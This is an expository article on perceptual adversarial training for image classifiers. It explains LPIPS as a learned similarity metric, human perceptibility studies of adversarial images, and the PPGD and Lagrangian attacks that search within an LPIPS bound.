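# Perceptual adversarial training with learned image similarity metrics

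## Adversarial training and the gap between pixel distance and human sight

Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) trains image classifiers, neural networks that sort images into a fixed list of classes, to give the same answer after small deliberate changes to an image. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) introduced it as an extension of ordinary adversarial training, which usually measures the size of a change by comparing pixel values. PAT instead uses a learned metric, usually LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), which compares the internal activations that two images produce in a neural network.

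### Adversarial examples and the min-max objective

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a classifier gets it wrong. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, gives a typical case. VGG-19, a standard image network, labels a photograph "robin" with 98.23% confidence. After an attack that changes each pixel value by at most 4/255 of the full range, the network predicts a different class, though a person still sees the same robin. Attackers usually find such changes with the same calculus used to train networks. Training computes how the loss, a measure of how wrong the network is, depends on the network's weights, and adjusts the weights to lower it. The attacker computes how the loss depends on the pixels and adjusts those to raise it. Anyone with a full copy of the network can do this (a "white-box"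 attack), and most robustness tests assume the attacker has one.

A claim of robustness must specify a threat model, the set of changes the attacker may make. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write it as all valid images z with d(x, z) ≤ ε, where x is the original image, d is a distance and ε is the bound. Almost all early work used an Lp norm for d. L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value, L2 is the Euclidean length of the whole change, and L0 is the number of pixels that differ.

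Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training the form that later methods, PAT included, have kept. With θ for the network's weights, y for the true label and L for the loss, the aim is

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{d(x,\tilde{x})\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\tilde{x},y)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is an attack that searches for the allowed image on which the network does worst. The outer minimum is ordinary training, except that the network learns from those worst images instead of the originals.

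Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats two operations. It takes a small step that raises the loss, and if the step has left the allowed set, it projects back to the nearest image inside. For an L∞ bound the update is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y))\big),$$

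where α is the step size and Π is the projection. Projecting is trivial here: clip every pixel value that has drifted more than ε from its original. For L2, shrink the whole change until its length is ε. That convenience goes some way to explaining why Lp norms dominate the field, and PAT has to give it up.

PGD can miss the true worst case, but when Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times from random points around each of several test images, the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They took this as evidence that other gradient-based attacks would do little better. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32×32 color images in ten classes such as airplanes and cats, their hardened network kept 46% accuracy under their strongest attacks. On MNIST, a dataset of 28×28 handwritten digits, accuracy stayed above 89%.

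Any protection the objective provides is limited to the allowed set, and an attacker has no reason to stay within it. Mądry and colleagues chose an L∞ ball as that set and left more comprehensive notions of perceptual similarity to future research.

### The attacks used for testing

Robustness papers therefore test on several kinds of change. L∞ and L2 attacks are the baseline, and AutoAttack is the standard tool for them. Croce and Hein built it because weak testing had made many defenses look more robust than they were. PGD can miss adversarial examples when a fixed step size stalls it or when a very confident network produces gradients that round to zero. AutoAttack combines four attacks that need no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that choose their own step sizes, one with a loss that does not depend on the scale of the network's outputs. The other two are FAB, a white-box attack of a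 different design, and Square Attack, which queries the network without using gradients. Croce and Hein ran the ensemble on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. It lowered accuracy below the published figure for all but two, and by more than 10% for 13 of them. They proposed it as a minimal test for new defenses. RobustBench, which *VanillaBench* (2026) describes as the most widely used standardized robustness benchmark, ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack.

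The remaining attacks fall outside the Lp framework. *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) introduced StAdv, which moves pixels instead of recoloring them. Each pixel of the new image takes its value from a slightly displaced point in the original, and the attack optimizes the displacements to fool the classifier. A penalty on differences between neighboring displacements keeps the warp smooth. Xiao and colleagues showed people an original and its altered copy side by side for two seconds and asked which looked more realistic. People picked the altered copy 47% of the time, where 50% would mean they could not tell the difference.

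ReColorAdv, described in *Functional Adversarial Attacks* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019), applies one function to the color of every pixel, so that, for example, all the reds in a picture become a lighter red together. The attack limits how far any color may move and penalizes functions that shift similar colors in different directions. Because edges and shading survive, a uniform shift can be much larger than independent pixel noise before anyone notices it. But when Laidlaw and colleagues later showed people pairs of images at the middle of three attack strengths, participants called 42% of the ReColorAdv pairs different, compared with 11% to 17% for L∞, L2, StAdv and JPEG attacks.

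*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) describes the JPEG attack, which converts small patches of the image into frequency coefficients, as the JPEG file format does, alters them within an L∞ bound, and converts them back to pixels. The elastic attack in the same paper is similar to StAdv and scales to large images. It optimizes a field of displacements, blurs the field so that nearby pixels move together, and uses it to warp the image.

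Laidlaw and colleagues use AutoAttack for their L∞ and L2 results, but it does not cover StAdv, ReColorAdv or JPEG attacks, and their results for those each rest on one attack algorithm. Measured accuracy under attack is an upper limit on robust accuracy, since a better attack could lower it. That limit is probably looser for these three attacks than for L∞ and L2.

### Where pixel norms and eyesight part ways

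Training against an Lp ball is not enough, because the ball does not roughly match the set of changes that people cannot see. It includes some visible changes and leaves out some invisible ones.

If a 32×32 RGB image consists of alternating black and white vertical stripes, each one pixel wide, shifting it sideways by one pixel swaps every black and white pixel. The L2 distance between the two images is 55.4, the largest possible for that size with pixel values between 0 and 1, yet both look like the same gray texture. Photographs with fine detail, such as fur, grass or brickwork, show the same effect to a lesser degree.

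L2 distance adds up the changes to an image without regard to where they fall. On a 224×224 color image with pixel values from 0 to 255, an L2 budget of 1,200 allows a change of about 3 levels to every value, which is very hard to see. The same budget also allows turning seven black pixels pure white, which makes a visible speck if they are clumped together on a dark coat.

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) argue in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* that a small Lp distance is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike. To show that it is not necessary, they point to slightly rotated and shifted CIFAR-10 images that still look like their originals but lie at an L2 distance of at least 15.8 from them, with at least 3,010 of the 3,072 pixel values changed.

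To test sufficiency, the researchers ran an experiment with 399 participants. Some labeled unaltered images, some labeled ordinary adversarial examples, and some labeled images altered to mislead people as well as the network while staying within a comparable Lp distance. For every norm, participants were much less accurate on the images meant to mislead people.

| Norm and dataset | Size of the change | Unaltered images | Ordinary adversarial examples | Images meant to mislead people too |
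|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, MNIST | about 4–5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2, CIFAR-10 | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The 3% is less strange than it looks because a team member edited the digits by hand, and a few well-placed strokes can turn one digit into another. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) illustrates the same weakness without any editing. Under L0, L1 (the sum of absolute changes) and L2, a picture from a different class can be closer to an example than a noisy copy of that example is.

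For their two CIFAR-10 results, Sharif and colleagues allowed much larger changes than the bounds now in use. Laidlaw and colleagues test their CIFAR-10 models at an L2 bound of 1 and an L∞ bound of 8/255, or about 0.03. Sharif and colleagues' limits were six and three times as large, respectively, and they concede that fooling people may be impossible at lower thresholds. For photographs, the claim that a small-norm change can alter the class people see is therefore weakly supported at current bounds.

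The claim about necessity is better supported, and it matters more for PAT. For L2 training to cover those slightly rotated images, the bound has to rise to about 16. But at a bound of 6 the set already contains images that people mislabel 43% of the time, and a network cannot sensibly learn the "right" label for images that no longer show the object. No L2 bound includes the harmless rotations and excludes the ruined images. A small bound leaves the rotations and warps uncovered, as in Laidlaw and colleagues' tests, where a CIFAR-10 model trained against L∞ attacks scored 49% against such attacks and 4.8% against StAdv.

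### Two wider threat models

One response is to train on a list of attacks. This requires the defender to know the attacks in advance, and Kang and colleagues argue that real adversaries don't limit themselves to known attacks. They cite online advertisers who perturb the pixels of their ads to get past ad blockers trained on the previous generation of ads. The alternative is to define a threat model broad enough to include attacks that nobody has invented yet, and there are two candidates.

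The *unrestricted* threat model includes any image that a classifier labels differently from people. The attacker may change an image as much and as obviously as they like, provided that people still agree on what it shows. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) set up an open contest under this threat model, with a dataset of birds and bicycles for defenders to tell apart.

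The *perceptual* threat model, which Laidlaw and colleagues adopt, is narrower. For an image x, it contains every image x̃ with d\*(x, x̃) ≤ ε\*, where d\* is the true perceptual distance, meaning how different two images look to a person, and ε\* is the threshold below which people cannot tell them apart. The threshold may vary from image to image.

An adversarial patch is a conspicuous printed pattern, such as a sticker on a traffic sign, that makes the network misclassify the whole scene. Patches belong to the unrestricted threat model because people can still read the sign, so its true class is unchanged, but they fall outside the perceptual threat model because people notice them. PAT is therefore not a defense against patches, even in theory, and a model's failure against them would not count against the method's central claim.

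Adversarial training can't use the perceptual threat model directly because nobody can compute d\*. It needs the distance and its gradient many times for every image, and human judges can't supply those. Laidlaw and colleagues propose replacing d\* with a learned distance, LPIPS, and keeping the rest of the min-max objective. For each training image, they search for the worst image within a fixed LPIPS distance and train on that. Since L∞, L2, spatial, color and JPEG changes all lie mostly inside the set of changes people can't see, a classifier that withstands the whole set should withstand each of them without being trained on any of them. The approach requires LPIPS to agree with human judgment even on images found by an optimizer, and an attack strong enough to find adversarial images in a set far more irregular than an Lp ball.

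### Datasets and measures of success

Most of the published tests use CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-100. ImageNet is the standard collection of labeled photographs in a thousand classes, and ImageNet-100 contains every tenth class, ordered by identifier in the WordNet dictionary. Kang and colleagues used the subset because adversarial training on all of ImageNet takes so much computing.

*Clean accuracy* is accuracy on unaltered images. Adversarial training usually lowers it, so a robustness figure means little without the clean one beside it.

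*Union accuracy* is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly under every attack in a list. It cannot exceed the model's accuracy against the most effective single attack, and it is usually lower because different attacks succeed on different images. It also depends on which attacks are listed. Laidlaw and colleagues use L∞, L2, StAdv and ReColorAdv on CIFAR-10 and add JPEG on ImageNet-100, which makes union accuracies on the two datasets hard to compare.

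*Unseen mean accuracy* averages a model's accuracy over the attacks it did not train against. It is more lenient than union accuracy because a high score on one attack can offset a low score on another. The set of attacks also differs between models. The published CIFAR-10 averages can be reproduced only by counting one of Laidlaw and colleagues' own perceptual attacks as unseen for the models trained on Lp attacks, but excluding it for the PAT models, which trained on a version of it. That attack reduces the other models' accuracy to nearly zero. The L2-trained model's published average is 25.3%, but it would be 33.6% over L∞, StAdv and ReColorAdv alone.

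## How LPIPS measures similarity and defines the set of allowed changes

LPIPS began as a tool for image processing, where engineers want to know whether a compressed or sharpened picture still looks like the original. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) based it on the observation that two pictures that look alike to people tend to produce similar activations inside a neural network, even one trained only to classify objects.

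### From two images to one number

The calculation needs a convolutional network, the usual kind for images. Each layer outputs a grid of locations, with one number per channel at each location. A channel responds to one kind of pattern, such as an edge at a certain angle in an early layer or a texture in a later one. Most work with LPIPS uses AlexNet, an early and fairly small classifier that has five convolutional layers with 64, 192, 384, 256 and 256 channels.

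Laidlaw and colleagues run both images through a network g and record the activations of L chosen layers. At each location they divide the list of channel values by its own Euclidean length, so that the list has length 1. Write ĝ_l(x) for the result at layer l. They then divide every value in a layer by the square root of w_l h_l, where w_l and h_l are the width and height of that layer's grid, and string the values from all the layers into one long vector φ(x). The LPIPS distance is the L2 distance between the two images' vectors:

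$$\phi(x)=\left(\frac{\hat g_1(x)}{\sqrt{w_1h_1}},\ldots,\frac{\hat g_L(x)}{\sqrt{w_Lh_L}}\right),\qquad d(x_1,x_2)=\lVert\phi(x_1)-\phi(x_2)\rVert_2 .$$

Dividing by the grid size makes each layer's contribution an average over its locations. Otherwise the early layers, which have the finest grids, would dominate the sum.

A network with one layer, one location and two channels can serve as an example. If the first image produces the activations (3, 4) and the second produces (4, 3), both lists have length 5, so they normalize to (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). The difference is (−0.2, 0.2), whose length is √0.08, or about 0.283. If the second image instead produces (30, 40), that also normalizes to (0.6, 0.8), and the distance is 0 even though both channels respond ten times as strongly. LPIPS therefore compares the mix of patterns at each location and ignores the overall strength of the response.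 A visible change will still rarely have a distance of exactly 0, because LPIPS uses several layers. Each channel adds its own constant before setting negative values to 0, so a stronger response in one layer usually changes the mix in the next.

Since only the mix of activations counts, the squared distance is the sum over layers of 2(1 − cos θ) averaged over locations, where θ is the angle between the two images' lists of activations at a location. The AlexNet activations used in LPIPS are never negative, so the angle cannot exceed 90° and each layer adds at most 2 to the squared distance. With five layers, the largest possible distance is √10, or about 3.16. Laidlaw and colleagues mostly use bounds between 0.25 and 1.

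Turning the list of channel values at every location in every layer by about 13° gives a distance of 0.5. In principle, an attacker could also reach 0.5 by replacing all the active channels with different ones at 2.5% of the locations in each layer and leaving the rest of the image alone. Pixel-wise L2 has the same weakness, so it allows a visible white speck on a dark coat. The weakness is harder to exploit in LPIPS because each location in a deep layer depends on a large part of the image, so altering even a small area disturbs many locations.

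### Weights fitted to human choices

In the original metric, Zhang and colleagues multiply each channel by a weight before comparing the images, and they don't take the square root at the end:

$$d_{\text{orig}}(x,x_0)=\sum_l \frac{1}{H_lW_l}\sum_{h,w}\big\lVert w_l\odot(\hat y^{\,l}_{hw}-\hat y^{\,l}_{0hw})\big\rVert_2^2 .$$

Here ŷ and ŷ₀ are the normalized activations of the two images, H_l and W_l are the height and width of the grid, and w_l now stands for the list of channel weights. With every weight set to 1, this is the square of Laidlaw and colleagues' distance, so the first pair of activations in the example would score 0.08 instead of 0.283. A bound of 0.5 therefore allows different changes in the two versions. *Perceptual Similarity Metric and Dataset*, Zhang, Isola and colleagues' guide to their LPIPS software, describes the weights as a default that users can switch off. Anyone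 checking a PAT bound with that package has to switch them off and take the square root.

The weights come from the Berkeley-Adobe Perceptual Patch Similarity dataset (BAPPS), for which Zhang and colleagues collected 484,000 human choices on Amazon Mechanical Turk. In each two-alternative forced choice, a worker saw a 64×64-pixel patch of a photograph and two distorted copies, and took about three seconds to pick the copy that looked closer to the original. Some distortions were simple operations such as noise, blur, color shifts, small warps and JPEG compression. Others were artifacts from 96 neural networks that they trained for the purpose. For testing only, they added the output of real software for enlarging, deblurring and colorizing pictures and for filling in video frames.

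They fit the channel weights without changing the network itself. For each patch, they compute the distances to the two copies and feed both into a small second network, which predicts which copy people chose. They adjust the weights to improve that prediction. No weight may fall below zero, since a larger difference in a channel should never reduce the measured distance between two images. AlexNet needs 1,152 weights, one per channel. About half end up at exactly zero, including nearly 80% of those in the first layer.

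A metric's score on BAPPS is the average percentage of workers who agree with its choice. Random guessing scores 50, and a typical person scores only 73.9 because people often disagree with one another. SSIM, in the table below, is an older formula that compares local brightness, contrast and structure.

| Metric | All test sets | Simple distortions | Colorizing software |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 on pixels | 63.2 | 59.9 | 63.5 |
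| SSIM | 63.1 | 60.3 | 58.1 |
| Untrained network | 64.3 | 60.5 | 62.8 |
| AlexNet, equal weights | 68.9 | 70.6 | 65.0 |
| AlexNet, fitted weights | 69.8 | 73.9 | 65.3 |
| People | 73.9 | 80.8 | 68.8 |

AlexNet with equal weights closes slightly more than half of the gap between the scores of pixel distance and people. Fitting the weights adds 0.9 points for AlexNet, and 1.4 and 2.2 points for the two other classifiers that Zhang and colleagues tried. Laidlaw and colleagues leave the weights out to avoid collecting human judgments for each new network, and these scores suggest that they lose little by doing so. Leaving the weights out also lets them compute LPIPS with a classifier that is still in training, for which fitted weights would go out of date at every step.

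The advantage over pixel distances is largest on the simple distortions, which include the shifts and warps that pixel distances measure poorly. It is smaller on the output of colorizing software, where AlexNet with equal weights is only 1.5 points ahead of L2.

Zhang and colleagues worried that people making a forced choice can decide for themselves which kind of similarity to judge, so they ran a second test with a right answer. Workers saw two patches for one second each, with a quarter-second gap, and said whether they were the same. Metrics that did well on the first test also did well on the second, with a correlation of 0.93. Neither test included distortions optimized to fool a classifier, so BAPPS alone can't show that LPIPS is accurate on adversarial examples.

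### The choice of network

Any convolutional classifier can supply the activations. With equal weights, AlexNet scores 68.9 on BAPPS, the very small SqueezeNet 68.6, and the much larger VGG 67.0. A network trained without human labels scores 68.4. Zhang and colleagues concluded that features good for recognizing objects are also good for judging similarity, which would imply that LPIPS improves as classifiers do.

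More accurate ImageNet classifiers do not necessarily measure perceptual similarity better. Kumar, Houlsby and colleagues (2022), in *Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?*, trained hundreds of classifiers on 64×64-pixel ImageNet pictures and scored each of them on BAPPS. Scores rose with classification accuracy, peaked among networks that were 20% to 40% accurate, and then fell. ResNet-18, which was 52.0% accurate, scored 68.5, while EfficientNet-B5, at 66.3%, scored 67.2. In their standard form, all the modern networks in the study did worse than AlexNet. Some very shallow networks beat it after only a few passes through the training data, reaching 70.2, about as good as networks trained directly on the human choices in BAPPS.

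Kumar and colleagues tested several explanations for the pattern, including that better classifiers are less sensitive to distortions, but none accounted for it. AlexNet's age is not a reason to avoid using it in PAT, and replacing it with a stronger classifier would probably make the metric slightly worse. The differences are small, though, since all the scores, from an untrained network's to a typical person's, fall between 64 and 74 on this scale.

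The choice of network matters more for the size of the bound, which is hard to interpret without knowing the network. Laidlaw and colleagues use the outputs of five layers from AlexNet and four from ResNet-50, the deeper classifier that they train with PAT. On ImageNet-100, AlexNet distances tend to be about twice as large as ResNet-50 distances for the same pair of images, so the researchers treat a ResNet-50 bound of 0.25 as comparable to an AlexNet bound of 0.5.

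### The neural perceptual threat model

LPIPS reached research on adversarial examples in 2019, when Jordan, Manoj and colleagues used it in *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples* to measure how much different attacks distort an image. They combined pixel noise with small warps like those of StAdv and tested the mixed attacks on a CIFAR-10 classifier trained against that combination. Noise alone, at an L∞ bound of 8/255, left the classifier with 36.1% accuracy. Allowing warps of up to 0.4 pixels as well cut accuracy to 22.8% and lowered the average LPIPS distance by 7%, which means the changes were less visible by this measure.

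Jordan and colleagues also ran an attack that looks for a misclassified image with the smallest possible LPIPS distance. Against a classifier trained on pixel noise, it succeeded on every image they tried. When the attack could use warps as well as noise, the distance required fell by about a third. A search confined to one kind of change therefore misses closer adversarial examples. But these attacks built their images from a short list of transformations, and Jordan and colleagues did not ask people whether a lower LPIPS distance made the changes harder to see.

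Laidlaw and colleagues do away with the list. Their *neural perceptual threat model* (NPTM) allows any image within a chosen LPIPS distance of the original, however the attacker produced it. If f is the classifier under attack and y the true label of x, the attacker succeeds with any image x̃ that satisfies

$$f(\tilde x)\neq y\quad\text{and}\quad d(x,\tilde x)=\lVert\phi(x)-\phi(\tilde x)\rVert_2\le\varepsilon .$$

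Where the perceptual threat model lets the threshold vary from picture to picture, the NPTM applies one bound ε to every image.

The definition involves two networks, the classifier f and the network g that computes φ. An attack is *self-bounded* if they are the same network and *externally bounded* if they are different, in which case g is usually AlexNet. In a self-bounded attack, the attacker has to change the classifier's prediction while barely changing its activations. An externally bounded attack is less constrained, because a change to the image can alter the classifier's activations a lot and g's only a little.

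Self-bounded training needs no second network, but the set of allowed images changes whenever the classifier's weights change. The set also differs between any two trained classifiers, so a self-bounded test is useless for comparing them. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore use the same AlexNet network to measure distance for all the models they evaluate, including those trained with self-bounded attacks.

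A single LPIPS bound can cover many kinds of attack only if their LPIPS distances are similar. Laidlaw and colleagues measured adversarial examples from the L∞, L2, JPEG, StAdv and ReColorAdv attacks and found that LPIPS distances were comparable across attack types, while Lp distances varied widely.

Even so, the training bounds on CIFAR-10 are smaller than the average distance between the test attacks and their original images. Measured with AlexNet, the average distance for L∞, L2, StAdv and ReColorAdv examples is 1.13, and the AlexNet training bound is 1. Measured with a PAT-trained ResNet-50, the average is 0.88 and the self-bounded training bound is 0.5. PAT classifiers that resist these attacks are often resisting changes somewhat larger than the training bound, so their robustness can't be explained entirely by the attacks falling within the NPTM.

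### The Mechanical Turk study

To test whether LPIPS matches human perception of adversarial examples, Laidlaw et al. repeated the same-or-different test from Zhang et al. with attacked images. Each pair had a photograph from ImageNet-100 and an adversarial copy, made against a classifier trained on the same type of attack. Workers on Mechanical Turk saw the two images in random order, with the same timing as the original test. An attack's perceptibility is the share of its pairs that workers called different. Workers also saw control pairs of identical images and called 4.1% of them different.

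The study covered seven attacks at three bounds each. Five were pixel, JPEG, warping and color attacks. The other two, PPGD and LPA, search directly within the NPTM, using AlexNet distances. Laidlaw and colleagues report a total of 14,000 annotations of 2,800 pairs. They also report about 1,000 annotations for each attack and bound, which would come to 21,000, the figure in their conference slides. With either total, each pair received between five and eight judgments on average.

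| Attack | Small, medium and large bound | Called different at small bound | At medium bound | At large bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ (pixel values 0–255) | 2, 4, 8 | 7% | 11% | 39% |
| L2 (pixel values 0–255) | 600, 1,200, 2,400 | 8% | 12% | 51% |
| JPEG | 0.0625, 0.125, 0.25 | 6% | 16% | 51% |
| StAdv | 0.025, 0.05, 0.1 | 8% | 17% | 37% |
| ReColorAdv | 0.03, 0.06, 0.12 | 14% | 42% | 75% |
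| PPGD (LPIPS) | 0.25, 0.5, 1 | 7% | 9% | 25% |
| LPA (LPIPS) | 0.25, 0.5, 1 | 14% | 27% | 45% |

Laidlaw and colleagues then computed the mean LPIPS distance of the pairs from each attack and compared it with the attack's perceptibility. With an AlexNet trained normally on ImageNet, the correlation was r = 0.94, the highest of any network they tried. With a normally trained ResNet-50, it was almost as high. Even with an untrained network, LPIPS distance correlated better with perceptibility than pixel-wise L2 distance did. They offer this as a reason to trust self-bounded training in its first few passes through the data, before the classifier has learned much. They conclude that the NPTM closely matches the true perceptual threat model.

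### How far the study supports the threat model

LPIPS reaches an r of 0.94, but pixel-wise L2 reaches 0.88 on the same test, according to the slides. Much of each correlation probably comes from the test's design. Every attack appears at a small, a medium and a large bound, and raising the bound increases the pixel distance, the LPIPS distance and the visibility of the change, so almost any sensible distance would do well.

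The sample is also small, with 21 data points if each attack at each bound counts as one, which gives a 95% confidence interval around 0.94 of roughly 0.86 to 0.98. That range includes the L2 figure, although a test that accounted for both correlations coming from the same images could detect a smaller difference. The study favors LPIPS over L2, but by much less than the general case against pixel distances would suggest.

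A more serious limitation is that the correlation compares averages over attacks. It shows that types of attack with a higher mean LPIPS distance tend to be more visible, but the threat model requires each individual image within the bound to look like its original. Averages can correlate well even when LPIPS is wrong about many individual images, because errors in opposite directions cancel. BAPPS tests individual patches, and there AlexNet with equal weights matches people's judgments 68.9% of the time, five percentage points less often than people agree with one another.

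Errors on single images matter because an attacker chooses which images to use. *E-LPIPS* (2019) reports that a deliberate search can find images that look very different from the original but are within a small LPIPS distance of it, and LPIPS can also assign large distances to nearly invisible changes.

The perceptibility figures show that the NPTM contains visible changes at the bounds in use. Workers called 27% of LPA pairs different at a bound of 0.5 and 45% at a bound of 1. Random answers explain little of this. If workers who saw no change still answered "different" 4.1% of the time, as they did for identical images, about 24% and 43% of the answers would reflect a change they noticed. Even at 0.25, the LPA figure of 14% is more than three times the rate for identical pairs. Laidlaw and colleagues describe the examples as imperceptible, but "usually hard to notice" would fit the lower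 bounds better, and even that would understate how visible the changes are at a bound of 1.

Attacks with the same LPIPS bound can also produce quite different amounts of visible change. At a bound of 0.5, workers called 9% of the PPGD pairs different and 27% of the LPA pairs. PPGD may stop further short of the bound, but a defender who picks the bound has to account for the more visible images too. Across all seven attacks, workers called between 9% and 42% of pairs different at the medium bounds, so the attacks are only loosely matched for visibility when Laidlaw and colleagues later compare them at that setting.

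The share of LPA pairs that people called different climbs steadily as the LPIPS bound rises from 0.25 to 1, so the table shows no sharp cutoff. *R-LPIPS* (Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues, 2023) nevertheless cites these results for the rule that people can see a difference once the LPIPS value passes 0.5. It also prints the squared formula with fitted weights, in which 0.5 is a different distance from 0.5 in the table.

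How visible a change is also depends on how people view the image. The workers saw each image for one second, and would probably have caught more of the changes with more time. But they could compare it with the original, which someone who comes across an adversarial image in ordinary use could not do. The percentages are best for comparing attacks under the same viewing conditions, and don't establish a universal limit of human sight.

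All the images in the study came from ImageNet-100. The CIFAR-10 experiments use much smaller images and compute external distances with an AlexNet trained on CIFAR-10, not the network that reached 0.94. Laidlaw and colleagues report no human judgments for that AlexNet or those images, so they have no measurement of how perceptible changes are at the CIFAR-10 bounds of 0.5 and 1.

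## Attacks that search within an LPIPS bound

A claim that a classifier is robust within an LPIPS bound is only as reliable as the attack used to test it. The usual attack for Lp bounds is PGD, which takes its step from the loss gradient and its projection from a simple formula. Neither method works when a network defines the distance. The same change to a pixel can move the activations a lot in one part of an image and hardly at all in another, so the gradient is no longer the best direction. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2022) also point out in *Optimization for Robustness Evaluation beyond $\ell_p$ Metrics* that the allowed set is often nonconvex. A straight line between two allowed images can then pass through forbidden ones, and no simple formula gives the nearest allowed image.

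Laidlaw and colleagues designed two attacks for such a set. Perceptual Projected Gradient Descent (PPGD) keeps PGD's two operations and approximates each of them. The Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA) lets the search leave the allowed set and penalizes it for doing so. Both attacks try to raise the margin loss,

$$\mathcal{L}(f(x),y)=\max_{i\neq y}\big(z_i(x)-z_y(x)\big),$$

where z_i is the raw score that the classifier gives to class i. The loss is negative while the true class y has the highest score, and it turns positive once another class overtakes it.

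### The PPGD step

Suppose the attack has reached an image x̃ and may now move a distance η, measured in LPIPS. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. Let J be the Jacobian of φ, a matrix that records how fast each normalized activation changes with each pixel value. For a small change δ, the loss rises by about gᵀδ and the activations move by about Jδ. The best step therefore solves

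$$\max_{\delta}\; g^{\top}\delta\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lVert J\delta\rVert_2\le\eta .$$

At the solution, the gradient of the objective has to point the same way as the gradient of the constraint. The first is g and the second is proportional to JᵀJδ, so JᵀJδ = μg for some number μ. Solving for δ and choosing μ so that the step has exactly the permitted length gives the formula that Laidlaw and colleagues prove as their Lemma 1:

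$$\delta^{*}=\eta\,\frac{(J^{\top}J)^{-1}g}{\lVert J(J^{\top}J)^{-1}g\rVert_2}.$$

If J were the identity matrix, LPIPS would be plain L2 distance and the formula would reduce to the usual step along the gradient.

A two-pixel image shows what the matrix does. Let J = diag(2, 0.5), so that the metric is four times as sensitive to the first pixel as to the second, and let g = (1, 1) and η = 0.1. Then JᵀJ is diag(4, 0.25), and its inverse is diag(0.25, 4). Multiplying the inverse by g gives (0.25, 4), which J maps to (0.5, 2), a vector of length 2.06. Scaling by 0.1/2.06 gives a step of about (0.012, 0.194). The second pixel moves 16 times as far as the first because the step depends on the square of the sensitivity ratio. A step of the same LPIPS length along the plain gradient would be (0.049, 0.049) and would raise the loss by 0.097, less than half of the 0.206 that the best step achieves.

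PPGD thus puts most of its change where LPIPS is least sensitive. This is useful for testing if people are also insensitive to those changes. If people are more sensitive to them, PPGD tends toward changes that people see but LPIPS underestimates.

For a 224×224 color image, JᵀJ has 150,528 rows and as many columns, and storing it at four bytes per entry would take about 90 gigabytes. Laidlaw and colleagues never build it. They solve JᵀJδ = g with the conjugate gradient method, which improves a guess step by step and needs only the products of the matrix with various vectors v. They compute each product in two stages. First they approximate Jv by nudging the image along v and seeing how the activations change:

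$$Jv\approx\frac{\phi(\tilde x+hv)-\phi(\tilde x)}{h},\qquad h=10^{-3}.$$

Then they hold that result fixed, take its dot product with φ, and compute the gradient of the dot product with respect to the pixels. This gradient equals JᵀJv. Neither stage requires inverting a matrix. The first takes one forward pass, which runs an image through the network, and the second takes one backward pass, which carries a gradient back to the pixels.

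In the two-pixel example, conjugate gradient starting from zero returns a multiple of the plain gradient after one iteration and the exact direction after two. An exact solution can take as many iterations as there are unknowns, but Laidlaw and colleagues stop after five, so on a real image the PPGD step is between the plain gradient and the optimum that Lemma 1 describes.

### Two ways back inside the bound

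After each step, PPGD checks the LPIPS distance from the original image x. If the distance exceeds ε, PPGD moves the image back within the bound. Laidlaw and colleagues tried two methods for doing this.

The bisection method moves the perturbed image x̃ back toward the original x along a straight line. Points on this line have the form x + α(x̃ − x), with α between 0 and 1. The LPIPS distance from x is zero at α = 0 and too large at α = 1, so it equals ε somewhere in between. The method tests the midpoint, keeps the half that contains the crossing, and repeats this ten times, which determines α to about one part in a thousand.

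Newton's method looks for an allowed image close to x̃, whether or not it lies on that line. It repeatedly applies the correction

$$\tilde x\leftarrow\tilde x-\big(d(\tilde x,x)-\varepsilon+s\big)\frac{\nabla d}{\lVert\nabla d\rVert_2^2},$$

where ∇d is the gradient of the distance with respect to the pixels. If the distance were linear, one correction would land just inside the bound. The small constant s = 0.01 adds a slight overshoot to help the method finish, and it usually needs two or three corrections.

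Bisection and Newton's method can give quite different images. In the two-pixel example, suppose the attack has changed the pixels by (0.05, 0.2). The distance is then 0.141, the bound is 0.1, and the loss has risen by 0.25. Bisection shrinks both changes by the same proportion, to (0.035, 0.141), which leaves a loss increase of 0.18. Newton's method without the overshoot ends near (0.016, 0.190) and leaves an increase of 0.21, because it mainly cuts the change to the first pixel, which used more distance per unit of loss. Newton's method does not always keep more of the increase, because it does not use the loss. If the pixel that affects the metric most also affects the classifier most, the correction mainly removes the change that was fooling the classifier.

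### The Lagrangian attack

LPA adapts the Carlini–Wagner attack (CW), a well-known method from 2017 that searches for small L2 changes by penalizing their size. Laidlaw and colleagues put LPIPS in place of L2 and charge only for the part of the distance beyond the bound:

$$\max_{\tilde x}\;\mathcal{L}(f(\tilde x),y)-\lambda\max\big(0,\;d(\tilde x,x)-\varepsilon\big).$$

The weight λ controls how heavily the attack penalizes images beyond the LPIPS bound. For an image 0.5 beyond the bound, the penalty at λ = 0.01 is only 0.005, so the bound barely affects the search. At λ = 100 the penalty is 50, which will usually exceed anything the attack could gain in classifier scores.

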